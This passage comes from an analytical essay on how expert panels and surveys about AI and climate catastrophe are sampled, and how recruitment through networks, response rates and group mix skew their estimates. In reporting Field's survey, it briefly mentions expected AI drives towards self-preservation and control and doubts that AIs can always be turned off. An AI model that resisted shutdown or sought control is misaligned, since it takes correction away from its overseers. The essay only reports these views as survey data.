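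The difference between this 25% and the 3% from the XPT's AI experts shouldn't be attributed to the referrals, because the institute specifically asked for people who were worried, and their median reflects that request. Neither figure from the collaboration estimates the opinion of any wider group, and the institute doesn't claim otherwise. But its summary reports that domain experts "predicted a 20% chance", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a survey result.

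The two sides were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI systems would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Recruiting from one network rather than the other would have made little difference to that last estimate.

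### Twenty opinions or two?

Both groups also said what evidence would change their minds. One of the most informative events they named was their own peers changing their minds. The institute thinks this is more likely to reflect trust than conformity, because careful colleagues who changed their view would probably be responding to new information, but it hasn't ruled out conformity.

Either way, opinions within one close-knit network are not independent, and a formula shows how much evidence this costs. Suppose n people's errors vary equally and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

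n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between answers is 0.5, 11 people provide about as much information as 1.8 independent respondents, and 1,000 people provide as much as just under 2. A researcher who keeps following referrals therefore learns little more after the first few answers. If she recruits from several unconnected circles, the correlation falls and each additional person adds more information.

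Nobody can calculate r for forecasts of extinction, because that would require knowing the errors. The same formula applies to superforecasters, who have learnt similar methods and may therefore make similar mistakes.

### Does the movement cause the concern?

If someone eventually published the split and it showed that experts with EA connections give much higher estimates than the rest, there would still be at least three possible explanations.

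As with a career in risk research, concern may lead people to join the movement, or membership may make them more concerned, whether through good arguments or through new friends' opinions. Knowledge could also cause both concern and membership. For example, a virologist who has studied engineered pathogens for years may conclude that they could kill billions, then join because few other places will pay her to work on prevention.

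Whichever of these three explanations is true, a sample that overrepresents network members will overestimate the field's average, as long as members give higher estimates. The explanation does matter for deciding whose estimate to believe. The members' higher figure deserves more weight than the field's average if it results from knowledge, and less if it results from friendship.

The XPT's data could help a little, because the organisers recorded both meetup attendance and hours of work on existential risk. If experts who had worked 200 hours but never attended a meetup also gave high estimates, membership would look less important. But there can't be many such experts. There would be about 20 among the 80 if hours and attendance were unrelated, and fewer if, as seems likely, those who worked more hours were also more likely to attend. Experts may also have put in 200 hours because they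 were already concerned about the risk.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that knowledge alone doesn't explain high estimates of AI risk. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would show they were wrong. Someone surrounded by worried colleagues might well overestimate how common the worry is, and would then not find it unusual for a referral list to be full of those colleagues.

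Moderate forecasts for the next few years don't necessarily show that extreme forecasts for the end of the century are careless, though. The adversarial collaboration looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together, and the best of them was expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap of more than 20. This suggests that people can share most of their short-range expectations and still disagree about 2100.

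### Leaving the movement out

A researcher who distrusts the movement could exclude its members, but she would then lose the people who have done much of the specialised work on human extinction. For years, few others studied extinction as a subject in its own right. The XPT's organisers deliberately approached organisations in this field because they wanted some experts with an interest in existential risk.

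A panel needs someone who knows the arguments for taking extinction by AI seriously, which is a good reason to include people from the movement. But it doesn't follow that 42% of the panel needs to have moved in circles where those arguments are popular. Specialists outside the movement are also harder to reach because nobody in the researcher's network knows them.

There is no neutral group to use in their place either. Superforecasters were selected for their accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, where it is usually right to predict that things will stay roughly as they are. In the collaboration, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species after a more intelligent one arrived. McCluskey found that many superforecasters in the XPT saw recent progress in AI as another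 round of hype. Their record is some reason to trust their low estimates, but on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 they did no better overall than the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus, another group of practised forecasters, put the chance of a global catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT, at 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. They put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 6%, compared with 2%. Alexander guesses that their estimates were higher because Metaculus is especially popular with people who already worry about extinction. He may be right, but the difference could just as easily arise because Good Judgment's tournaments are especially popular with people who aren't worried about it.

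AI companies and circles of sceptics are selected groups too. If a computer scientist who finds talk of extinction ridiculous asks his friends to recommend sensible colleagues for a survey, his sample will match the right-hand side of the referral table. His third wave will be 22% members, compared with 33% in an endless chain, and his estimate will be too low for the same reason that the movement's would be too high.

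## What do hand-picked panels measure?

A researcher with no complete list of experts can decide what kinds of experts to include, find some of each and invite them by name. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, built its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) this way and has surveyed its members about once a month since June 2025. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

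### Chosen for influence

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they want the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. This is a sensible population to study, since these experts can shape policy whether or not they are right. But it defines experts by their influence and doesn't require them to know how a catastrophe might unfold. In the four-step extinction scenario described earlier, the panel's groups cover AI capability well and loss of control partly. The panel has no separate group for virologists, nuclear-weapons specialists or emergency planners.

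Murphy and colleagues also tagged everyone on the original list who had ties to effective altruism, using a very broad definition of those ties. The tag covered anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, global catastrophic risks or existential risks, along with people who had funding ties to the movement or publicly endorsed it. Only 14.3% of the list qualified, so if the tagging is accurate, catastrophe specialists made up at most that share.

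The team inferred whom policymakers consult from citations, jobs and public honours. The paper doesn't describe a survey asking policymakers directly. A minister may rely more on a former colleague, a company's lobbyist or her own civil servants, and most of these people would be missing from LEAP's lists. Still, titles and a high media profile are reasonable signs that someone gets consulted, which is what the team wanted to identify, even if they may be poor signs of expertise.

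### Where the names came from

"Hand-picked" describes the groups better than the individuals, because the team mostly used written rules to find the names within each group.

| Group | First list | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | The 200 most-cited authors on AI, 100 highly cited authors in early or mid-career, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two large conferences | More authors from the same citation database, and eight professors from each of ten leading departments |
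| Economics | 323 authors on AI, technology or growth, and 60 current and former members of a standing panel of prominent US economists | Speakers and attendees at events on the economics of AI |
| Industry | 209 main contributors to models from 20 leading developers, and 370 technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million | More people from both kinds of company |
| Policy | Up to five researchers, drawn at random, from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes | More people from think tanks where few had responded, and staff of the research group Epoch AI |

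The citation rule favours very famous people. Among the computer scientists it selected for whom figures were available, the median had nearly 138,000 citations. The vision researcher in the earlier example, with 40,000, has less than a third of that. The search also covered topics such as handwriting recognition, earthquake warnings and forecasts of sunlight for solar power, so someone could qualify through highly cited work that has little to do with the systems people worry about.

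The team also invited people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 or 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI who fit one of the four groups. Twelve joined the panel.

Referrals added another 172 names. The team asked people to suggest two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is a good way to counter the habit of recommending like-minded colleagues, although people can only name opponents they have heard of. Referred candidates also had to meet the rules for another group or have enough citations, but this excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

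### Who accepted

The table shows how many people from each list completed at least one survey. It includes the later additions, and everyone is grouped by the list on which the team found them.

| List | People on the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

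The total is 59 short of the 339 experts the paper reports elsewhere. Murphy and colleagues don't explain the gap, but referrals may account for much of it. The group sizes also differ because the team later reclassified panellists by their current jobs, so a highly cited academic who now works at an AI company counts as industry.

By comparison, 60 of the 67 superforecasters the team invited took part. LEAP pays experts about $167 a survey, twice what it pays superforecasters, but that is probably too little to attract many engineers at leading AI companies.

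Murphy and colleagues compared the people who responded with everyone on the original list, rather than with those who declined. Since so few accepted, the two comparisons would give similar results. Respondents were slightly less experienced, with 50% having worked in their field for over ten years, against 56% of the list. Two other differences were much larger. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the list but 28% of respondents, and staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents. This implies that people with such ties were about 2.3 times as likely to take part as those without them, and that lab staff were about 0.4 times as likely as everyone else. (Both ratios are approximate because the respondents include people whom the team added later.)

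Interest in the subject or familiarity with the institute could explain the first difference. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of just over $1 million to create the panel. Someone with ties to the movement may be more willing to answer an email from the institute than an engineer who has never heard of it.

The team corrected for these differences with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. If 28 people in a panel of 100 have ties to the movement, each of them would first get a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of about 1.19, which makes the weighted shares 14% and 86%. The researcher then does the same for age, gender, education and other traits, and repeats the cycle until the panel matches the list reasonably well on all of them.

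Raking hardly changed LEAP's results. Across all the experts' forecasts in the first three waves, the typical change in the median was zero, and the largest was 0.38 of the standard deviation of the answers. Overrepresenting the movement therefore probably did little harm to forecasts on topics such as AI's electricity use. Forecasts of catastrophe could be more sensitive to who is on the panel, because views on catastrophe are part of what draws people to the movement.

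Halving the weight of panellists tagged for effective altruism also halves the weight of most of the specialists in catastrophe, because the tag covers everyone who works mainly on AI safety or catastrophic risk. A researcher who wants to know what influential people think should make this correction, but one who wants the best estimate of the risk might prefer to leave those panellists' weights unchanged or even raise them.

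### Four groups with similar forecasts

The four expert groups in LEAP's first three waves differed surprisingly little. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. If the groups had held identical views, chance alone would have produced about 20.

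The team considers 32 close to what chance would produce. It is somewhat more, but the comparisons overlap heavily because the same people answered 14 questions for several dates and levels of confidence, so one unusual group of economists could produce a cluster of significant results. Either way, the finding does not support the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI while company employees are too enthusiastic about it.

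With groups this small, a test can miss a real difference. The median expert predicted that self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 12%. By a rough calculation, a test comparing two groups of 76 experts would miss a difference that large about one time in five. But if differences that large were common, several hundred of the 408 comparisons would have been significant, so the expert groups can't have differed that much on most questions.

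Individual experts disagreed a great deal. When asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, a quarter said at least half, and another quarter said less than 10%. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and the rest came from each person's own uncertainty. Since the disagreement is mostly within groups, the panel's mix of economists and engineers matters little for these questions. Which economists and engineers accept the invitation could matter a lot, and the similarity between groups doesn't help to check whether it does.

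It also doesn't show that the groups agree about catastrophe. The 14 questions covered topics such as mathematics tests, investment, AI companions and the use of AI at work. The questions most relevant to catastrophe were about how fast AI would progress and how much it would affect society. People can agree about both and still disagree about the danger. In the institute's earlier adversarial collaboration, the worried participants and the sceptics had similar expectations of AI's capabilities but very different estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe.

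The survey's format may also have made the groups' forecasts more similar. Everyone received the same background information, which often included a recent value of the quantity in question. Surveys about catastrophe can't provide this, because no recent value exists. An economist and an engineer who are both told that AI assists with 2% of working hours will probably give more similar forecasts than if each had started from a guess. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared information makes the forecasts less independent.

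### A question about catastrophe

In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its panel of experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. As in the XPT, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people die within five years. The experts gave their estimates first assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and then assuming that it progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

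| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Forecasters who expected high risk and those who expected low risk agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first lead governments to act.

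The experts' 10% chance of catastrophe from AI is conditional on rapid progress. An overall figure also requires the probability of each scenario and an estimate of the risk in the moderate one. In the first wave, in 2025, the average expert gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This is a rough guide, since it combines averages with medians and uses two surveys almost a year apart. Still, it lies between the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for the same kind of catastrophe and the superforecasters' 2%.

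The institute's summary omits the estimates of the superforecasters and the four expert groups, so it doesn't show whether the agreement about electricity and drugs extends to catastrophe. It does compare experts and superforecasters on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. In the XPT, superforecasters had been less worried than experts, but those forecasts were about far larger disasters.

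The panel lost members over time. Completed expert surveys fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. At launch, 399 experts and superforecasters had completed at least one survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 completed both the first wave and the eighth, which ended in May 2026.

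Among the 264, experts' ratings of AI's likely effect on society by 2040 rose by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters' by 0.39. A change in membership can't explain these increases, because the same people gave the earlier and later ratings. It is harder to check whether dropout affected the catastrophe forecasts, because the early waves covered capabilities and adoption, and anyone who left after them probably never gave a catastrophe forecast.

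### Ninety-two names

Schuett and colleagues relied much more on personal judgment to make the list for their 2023 survey. They chose each of the 92 people themselves instead of using a ranking or a random draw, and they acknowledged that the list was probably biased towards people they knew.

This could happen without any favouritism. Suppose 400 people would be suitable (these numbers are invented), and the researchers know 100 of them. The names of people they know come to mind first, so they list 60 of those 100 and 32 of the other 300. On the survey's scale from −2 to 2, suppose the people they know would rate a safety practice at 1.5 on average, and the others at 0.9. The average for all 400 is 1.05, but the average for the list is 1.29.

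Schuett's team could not have calculated such a correction, because there is no count of the suitable people they didn't know. The team admitted the problem, which gives readers reason to be careful but no way to know how far to adjust the result. LEAP's researchers can at least compare their respondents with a list of names drawn mostly from databases.

One advantage of a short personal list is that it can include people who are hard to find by rule. LEAP's industry lists depend on companies naming the people who built their models and on a commercial database having contact details for staff. Some companies had too few publicly named staff to fill their places. A researcher with friends at such a company could ask them who does the relevant work.

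### Who decides the mix, and who could rebuild the list

In a survey of conference authors, the researchers choose the conferences, but the mix of specialties and the shares of students and industry employees depend on who published that year. LEAP's researchers set the mix themselves. They give each of their four groups a quarter of the total weight, although industry supplied 36% of the invitations used for the comparison with respondents, and policy people make up 35% of the panel.

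Giving each of the four groups a quarter of the weight is a reasonable convention, but nobody has counted the people whom policymakers consult, so the weights can't be matched to the true proportions. The weighting has no effect if the groups agree. But suppose policy people on average put the chance of a catastrophe at 12% and the other three groups put it at 4%. The panel's mean would be 6.8% if every panellist counted equally and 6% if every group did. Adding virologists as a fifth group would have changed the mean again.

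Outsiders could rebuild much of LEAP's list because the paper gives the databases, search terms, cut-offs and, in many cases, access dates. It also records a clerical error that led the team to invite the top 57 economists from one ranking instead of the top 50. Someone who repeated the procedure could not recreate the referrals, and would get different engineers and think-tank staff because the team drew many of them at random. But the new sample would still come from nearly the same population, which would be enough to test whether the results hold up. Nobody could do this for the 92 names, because the people who chose them relied partly on their own judgment.

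The Forecasting Research Institute has also convened panels on nuclear war, in 2024, and on AI and biological risk, the subject of its July 2025 paper *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. LEAP's method would be harder to use for these hazards. LEAP found its computer scientists through a citation database that covers scholarly work in general, so a researcher could easily use it to rank virologists or political scientists who write on deterrence, but the ranking would leave out people whose work is secret, such as the virologist at the government laboratory in the earlier example. The researcher would probably need a personal introduction to reach her, and an outsider could not repeat that step.

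## How much does the answer change with the group asked?

Separate surveys are a poor way to compare groups because they usually differ in wording and date as well as in who was asked. The XPT and AI Impacts' surveys differed in all three ways. To isolate the effect of the group, a researcher has to ask several groups the same questions at about the same time.

### Four groups, one questionnaire

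*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that was sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The second group had attended one or both of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence. Most of them did technical work and wanted the field to return to building machines with general abilities. The third group was the members of the Greek AI association, which admits only published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

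Everyone received the same few questions. Human-level AI meant a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents had to assume that it would eventually exist. An "extremely bad" outcome meant an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median year for a 90% chance | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
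|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy-of-AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| General-AI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The groups nearly agreed on when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Counted from 2012, the latest median date is only about a third further away than the earliest. But the highest estimate of the probability of catastrophe is four times the lowest.

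Expecting faster progress explains little of this difference. Respondents from the philosophy conference and the Greek association gave similar chances, 60% and 55%, that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching human level, but the philosophy conference respondents put the chance of catastrophe three times as high. People at the general-AI conferences gave more than half of their probability to either catastrophe or an extremely good outcome, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors. They weren't simply more pessimistic, since they gave 28% to an extremely good outcome.

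Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted all three conferences, so the participants knew who was writing to them. They made up 36% of the people invited and 68% of those who answered. Weighting each group by its number of invitations would lower the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome from 18% to about 12%, but would move the mean year for a 50% chance of human-level AI only from 2081 to about 2087. That weighting isn't right either, because Greek researchers would then account for nearly half of the result. No combination of these four groups represents AI researchers in general, so the pooled 18% doesn't represent the views of any identifiable population.

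### Hubert Dreyfus declines

Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, was one of the main speakers at the philosophy conference. He refused to fill in the questionnaire, which he considered biased and "a waste of time", and he thought "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". He let Müller and Bostrom publish his reply.

He would have had little influence on the dates even if he had answered, because a question about when something will happen is poorly suited to recording the views of people who think it won't. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, but Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. Twenty-eight people ticked "never" for the 90% date.

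Müller and Bostrom checked whether the nonrespondents were mostly sceptics like Dreyfus. They picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI sooner than that group's earlier respondents had. The conference participant's dates were earlier than the conference group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom were cautious about the numbers, but concluded that they had found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected a later date.

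Three answers can't settle this. The other 25 people did not reply even to a personal message, and anyone as firmly opposed as Dreyfus was probably among them. Even a random sample of three would tell us little, because if half of all the non-respondents agreed with Dreyfus, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the sample included nobody who did.

The follow-up also compared only dates, on which the groups had barely differed, so it provides no evidence about catastrophe. It left out the Greek association, where 90% had not answered, because the invitation had gone to a mailing list and there was no record of who had replied.

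### Safety fellows and conference authors in one sample

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey sent to 1,090 people, about 10% of whom answered. Most of those invited had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. Field also invited around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of ERA, an AI safety programme in Cambridge that funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers in the sample were ERA fellows.

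The 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

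| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

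The average answers of academics and people in industry differed by at most half a point on each of the nine statements. The safety researchers differed sharply from both groups on whether the danger is overstated, but hardly at all on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. The safety researchers' averages are unreliable because the paper's percentages imply that there were only about eight of them.

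The tool cluster was also less familiar with ideas from AI safety, such as scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). Among respondents who knew this idea fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

It could also be that people who are already worried read more about safety. In a small experiment that bears on this, the survey randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, opinions might have changed a bit more, although people can't learn much from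 a few minutes' reading.

The recruitment alone could also produce clusters. Suppose a survey has 80 conference authors whose opinions on two statements are unrelated. Twenty accept both "AI is a tool" and "the risk is overstated", 20 reject both, 20 accept only the first, and 20 accept only the second. A researcher then adds 20 safety fellows, all of whom reject both. Half of the people who think AI is a tool still reject the claim that the risk is overstated, but among everyone else that share has risen from half to two thirds. The two opinions are now correlated in the full sample, although they are still unrelated among the conference authors.

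Field's figures allow a rough estimate of how large this effect was. When a sample mixes two groups, the difference between them contributes this much to the correlation between two answers:

share of one group × share of the other × gap on one question × gap on the other ÷ product of the two standard deviations

Eight of the 86 people were safety researchers. They scored about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether risks are overstated and 1.6 points lower on whether we can turn AI off. Multiplying these two differences by the product of the groups' shares (about 0.084), then dividing by both standard deviations (1.19 and 1.32), gives the correlation that the difference between the groups would produce by itself, about 0.15. Field built the clusters from correlations of at least 0.25, so the safety researchers probably strengthened the pattern but didn't create it.

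The link with familiarity is more fragile. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on) had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, and the eight safety researchers could account for nearly all of it. The paper doesn't report the groups' average familiarity with this term, but if safety researchers averaged 3.5 on the scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else averaged 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.3, combining the two groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.22.

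Self-selection among the conference authors may also have made the two clusters look further apart than they are in the profession, if people with strong views on either side responded more often than people with mixed views. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond, and reports averages by type of job partly for that reason. But the main correlations pool all respondents. Recalculating them for the academics alone would show how much the fellows contributed.

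### Scientists and economists on the cost of warming

The most striking difference between groups comes from research on climate change. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) reports interviews with 19 natural and social scientists about the economic effects of warming. William Nordhaus, an economist, had built an early and influential model of how climate and the economy affect each other. According to *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021), the panel consisted of ten economists, four other social scientists and five natural scientists and engineers, and included Nordhaus himself.

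He asked how much of the world's output would be lost if the planet warmed by 3°C by 2090, by 6°C by 2175 or by 6°C by 2090. People gave low, middle and high estimates for each case. *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) reprints 18 people's answers for the two cases that end in 2090. The averages of the middle estimates were as follows.

| Group | Output lost at 3°C | Output lost at 6°C |
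|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 | 3.6% | 10.4% |

The natural scientists, who seem to have been only two people, expected about nine times as much damage as the mainstream economists. The group's averages match the averages for two respondents who expected losses of 21% and 5% at 3°C, about a fourfold difference. The environmental economists' averages likewise match those for three respondents, who answered 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. The other 13 respondents all answered between 0% and 3%.

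A third climate scientist took part in the interviews but refused to give figures. He told Nordhaus, "I marvel that economists are willing to make quantitative estimates" when they had only a global average temperature to go on. Dreyfus also objected to the question, but this scientist's refusal left the survey without figures from a third of its most worried group.

Keen and colleagues want policymakers to reject economists' damage estimates altogether, and they treat this panel as a survey of non-experts. Eight of the ten economists worked outside environmental economics, so the complaint is fair. But it also applies to the scientists, who can understand how the atmosphere behaves without knowing how much output a hotter world would lose.

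They also get two details wrong. They infer that the three people who expected 3°C of warming to cause a loss above 3% were the three climate scientists. That is impossible if one of the scientists gave no figures, and one of the people who expected such a loss was evidently an environmental economist. They also say that the scientists expected 30 times as much damage as the economists. But the passage they quote from Nordhaus is about the potential for a "calamitous outcome", which his survey also covered and which probably meant a lasting loss of at least a quarter of the world's output. The two professions differed by a factor of about 30 on that outcome, and by a factor of nine on the expected damage.

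Some of the disagreement was about what counts as damage. One economist set aside the value of species existing for their own sake, saying "I don't care about ants except for drugs". Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected large losses tended to put more of them outside the national accounts, which leave out things like extinct species. Two respondents could expect the same physical effects from warming and still give very different percentages for the damage.

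The average depended heavily on the mix of professions. According to Keen and colleagues, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used the 3.6% average in its 2014 report. Weighting the three groups equally would have raised it to 7%. When Nordhaus used the survey to test his model, he dropped the three highest and three lowest answers. This is a common precaution against eccentric responses, but here it removed every natural scientist and halved the average to about 1.8%.

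Some risk analysts argue that when groups see a problem very differently, researchers should publish each group's estimate separately instead of averaging them. Roughgarden and Schneider cite this advice but mostly pool the answers because the groups are small.

In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) surveyed several hundred economists and climate scientists. He asked how likely climate change was to reduce economic output by various amounts, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent a very large reduction. From their answers he calculated the harm done by each ton of carbon dioxide. The economists' answers implied about $170 a ton and the climate scientists' $300 or more. The scientists' estimate was higher, as in 1994, but by less than a factor of two. This doesn't show that the professions have converged, because the two surveys measured different quantities.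 The 1994 ratio was also likely to be unreliable because it was based on only two scientists. Pindyck also found very large differences between individual experts.

Economists' views have changed since 1994, too. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. On average they expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to cost around 10% of output. That is close to the 13% from natural scientists in 1994, but the two surveys are two decades apart, so the small gap doesn't show that the professions hardly disagreed.

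### When the group matters most

Disagreement within a group and disagreement between groups affect a survey differently. If economists disagree among themselves, a researcher can question more of them, and the high and low answers will tend to cancel out, provided the people who respond are typical economists. Differences between groups don't cancel out. They shift the average whenever the sample has the wrong mix, by an amount that is easy to calculate for two groups:

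error in the mean = (a group's share of the sample − its true share) × gap between the two groups' means

If economists make up 70% of a panel when they should make up 50%, and their average forecast differs from everyone else's by 10 percentage points, the panel's mean forecast is off by 2 points, regardless of the panel's size.

The gap between groups can be large even when most of the disagreement is within them. In the 2012–2013 survey, people from the three conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 22% on average, and the two technical groups put it at about 7%. The paper doesn't give the spread of individual answers. If the spread was 20 percentage points among both the conference participants and the technical groups, which is a guess, the difference between the two would account for only about a tenth of the variation between people. A researcher who surveyed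 only the conference participants would still get an average about three times as high as one who surveyed only the technical groups.

Group membership explains less than 1% of the variation in the dates people gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The four groups' mean dates were at most 25 years apart, while the standard deviations within groups ranged from 110 to 200 years, inflated by a few people who named dates in the very distant future. In the 1994 climate survey, group membership explains about half of the variation, if the two scientists and three environmental economists are matched to their answers correctly.

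Other studies show a similar contrast. LEAP's economists, engineers and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts of AI's progress and adoption over the next few years, while the XPT's experts and superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction through AI that differed by a factor of eight. LEAP's panellists could often start from recent figures, but people forecasting extinction have to start from assumptions about how the world works, many of which come from their training and colleagues.

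The pattern has exceptions, since long-range dates can also depend heavily on who answers. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, forecasts from authors who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America differed by 44 years. Ratios can also exaggerate differences between small probabilities. The XPT's factor of eight is a gap of less than three percentage points, so a panel with the wrong mix of experts and superforecasters would be off by a point or two. An error of that size hardly matters when judging whether extinction is more likely than not, but it matters a great deal when comparing the risk with that of an asteroid strike.

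Researchers also find differences only between the groups they choose to compare. Employer, the obvious way to divide AI experts, made little difference in Field's survey or to the extinction estimates of the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed. Field found a larger gap between safety researchers and other respondents, as did Müller and Bostrom between people who attend conferences on AI's long-term future or philosophy and people who mostly build AI systems. Researchers who compared only university staff with company engineers could easily conclude that it doesn't matter whom they ask.

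## Does a panel need to be representative, or only accurate?

Different groups of experts can give different forecasts, so researchers need to choose a group that suits their purpose. Suppose a health ministry is preparing for an engineered pandemic. It might want to know whether virologists as a profession are worried, to help it persuade the treasury. It might want to know which outcomes a serious scientist could defend as plausible, so that its plans don't overlook one. Or it might want the probability of such a pandemic, so that it can weigh the cost of a vaccine stockpile against the deaths it would prevent.

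| What the ministry wants | Whom to invite | What to publish | What would spoil the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the profession | A random sample of virologists | The average and the spread | A bad list, or silence from one camp |
| The range of defensible views | An able advocate of each position | Each position, with its number and its reasons | Missing a position, or admitting a foolish one |
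| An accurate probability | Whoever forecasts such events best | One combined forecast | Having no way to tell who forecasts best |

A panel needs to be representative if it is meant to describe what a profession believes, and that description can be correct even when the profession is wrong. A forecast only needs to be accurate, and an accurate one could come from three people who represent nobody. Confusion arises when a panel built for one purpose is used for the other. AI Impacts' surveys, for example, describe the opinions of conference authors, but someone who reads the 5% figure in a newspaper probably takes it as a measure of the danger.

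### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

In the 1980s, two large studies used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States and got significantly different results. The government and the power industry then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. In its 1997 guidelines, the committee said every study should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the views that the informed technical community would hold if it did the study itself.

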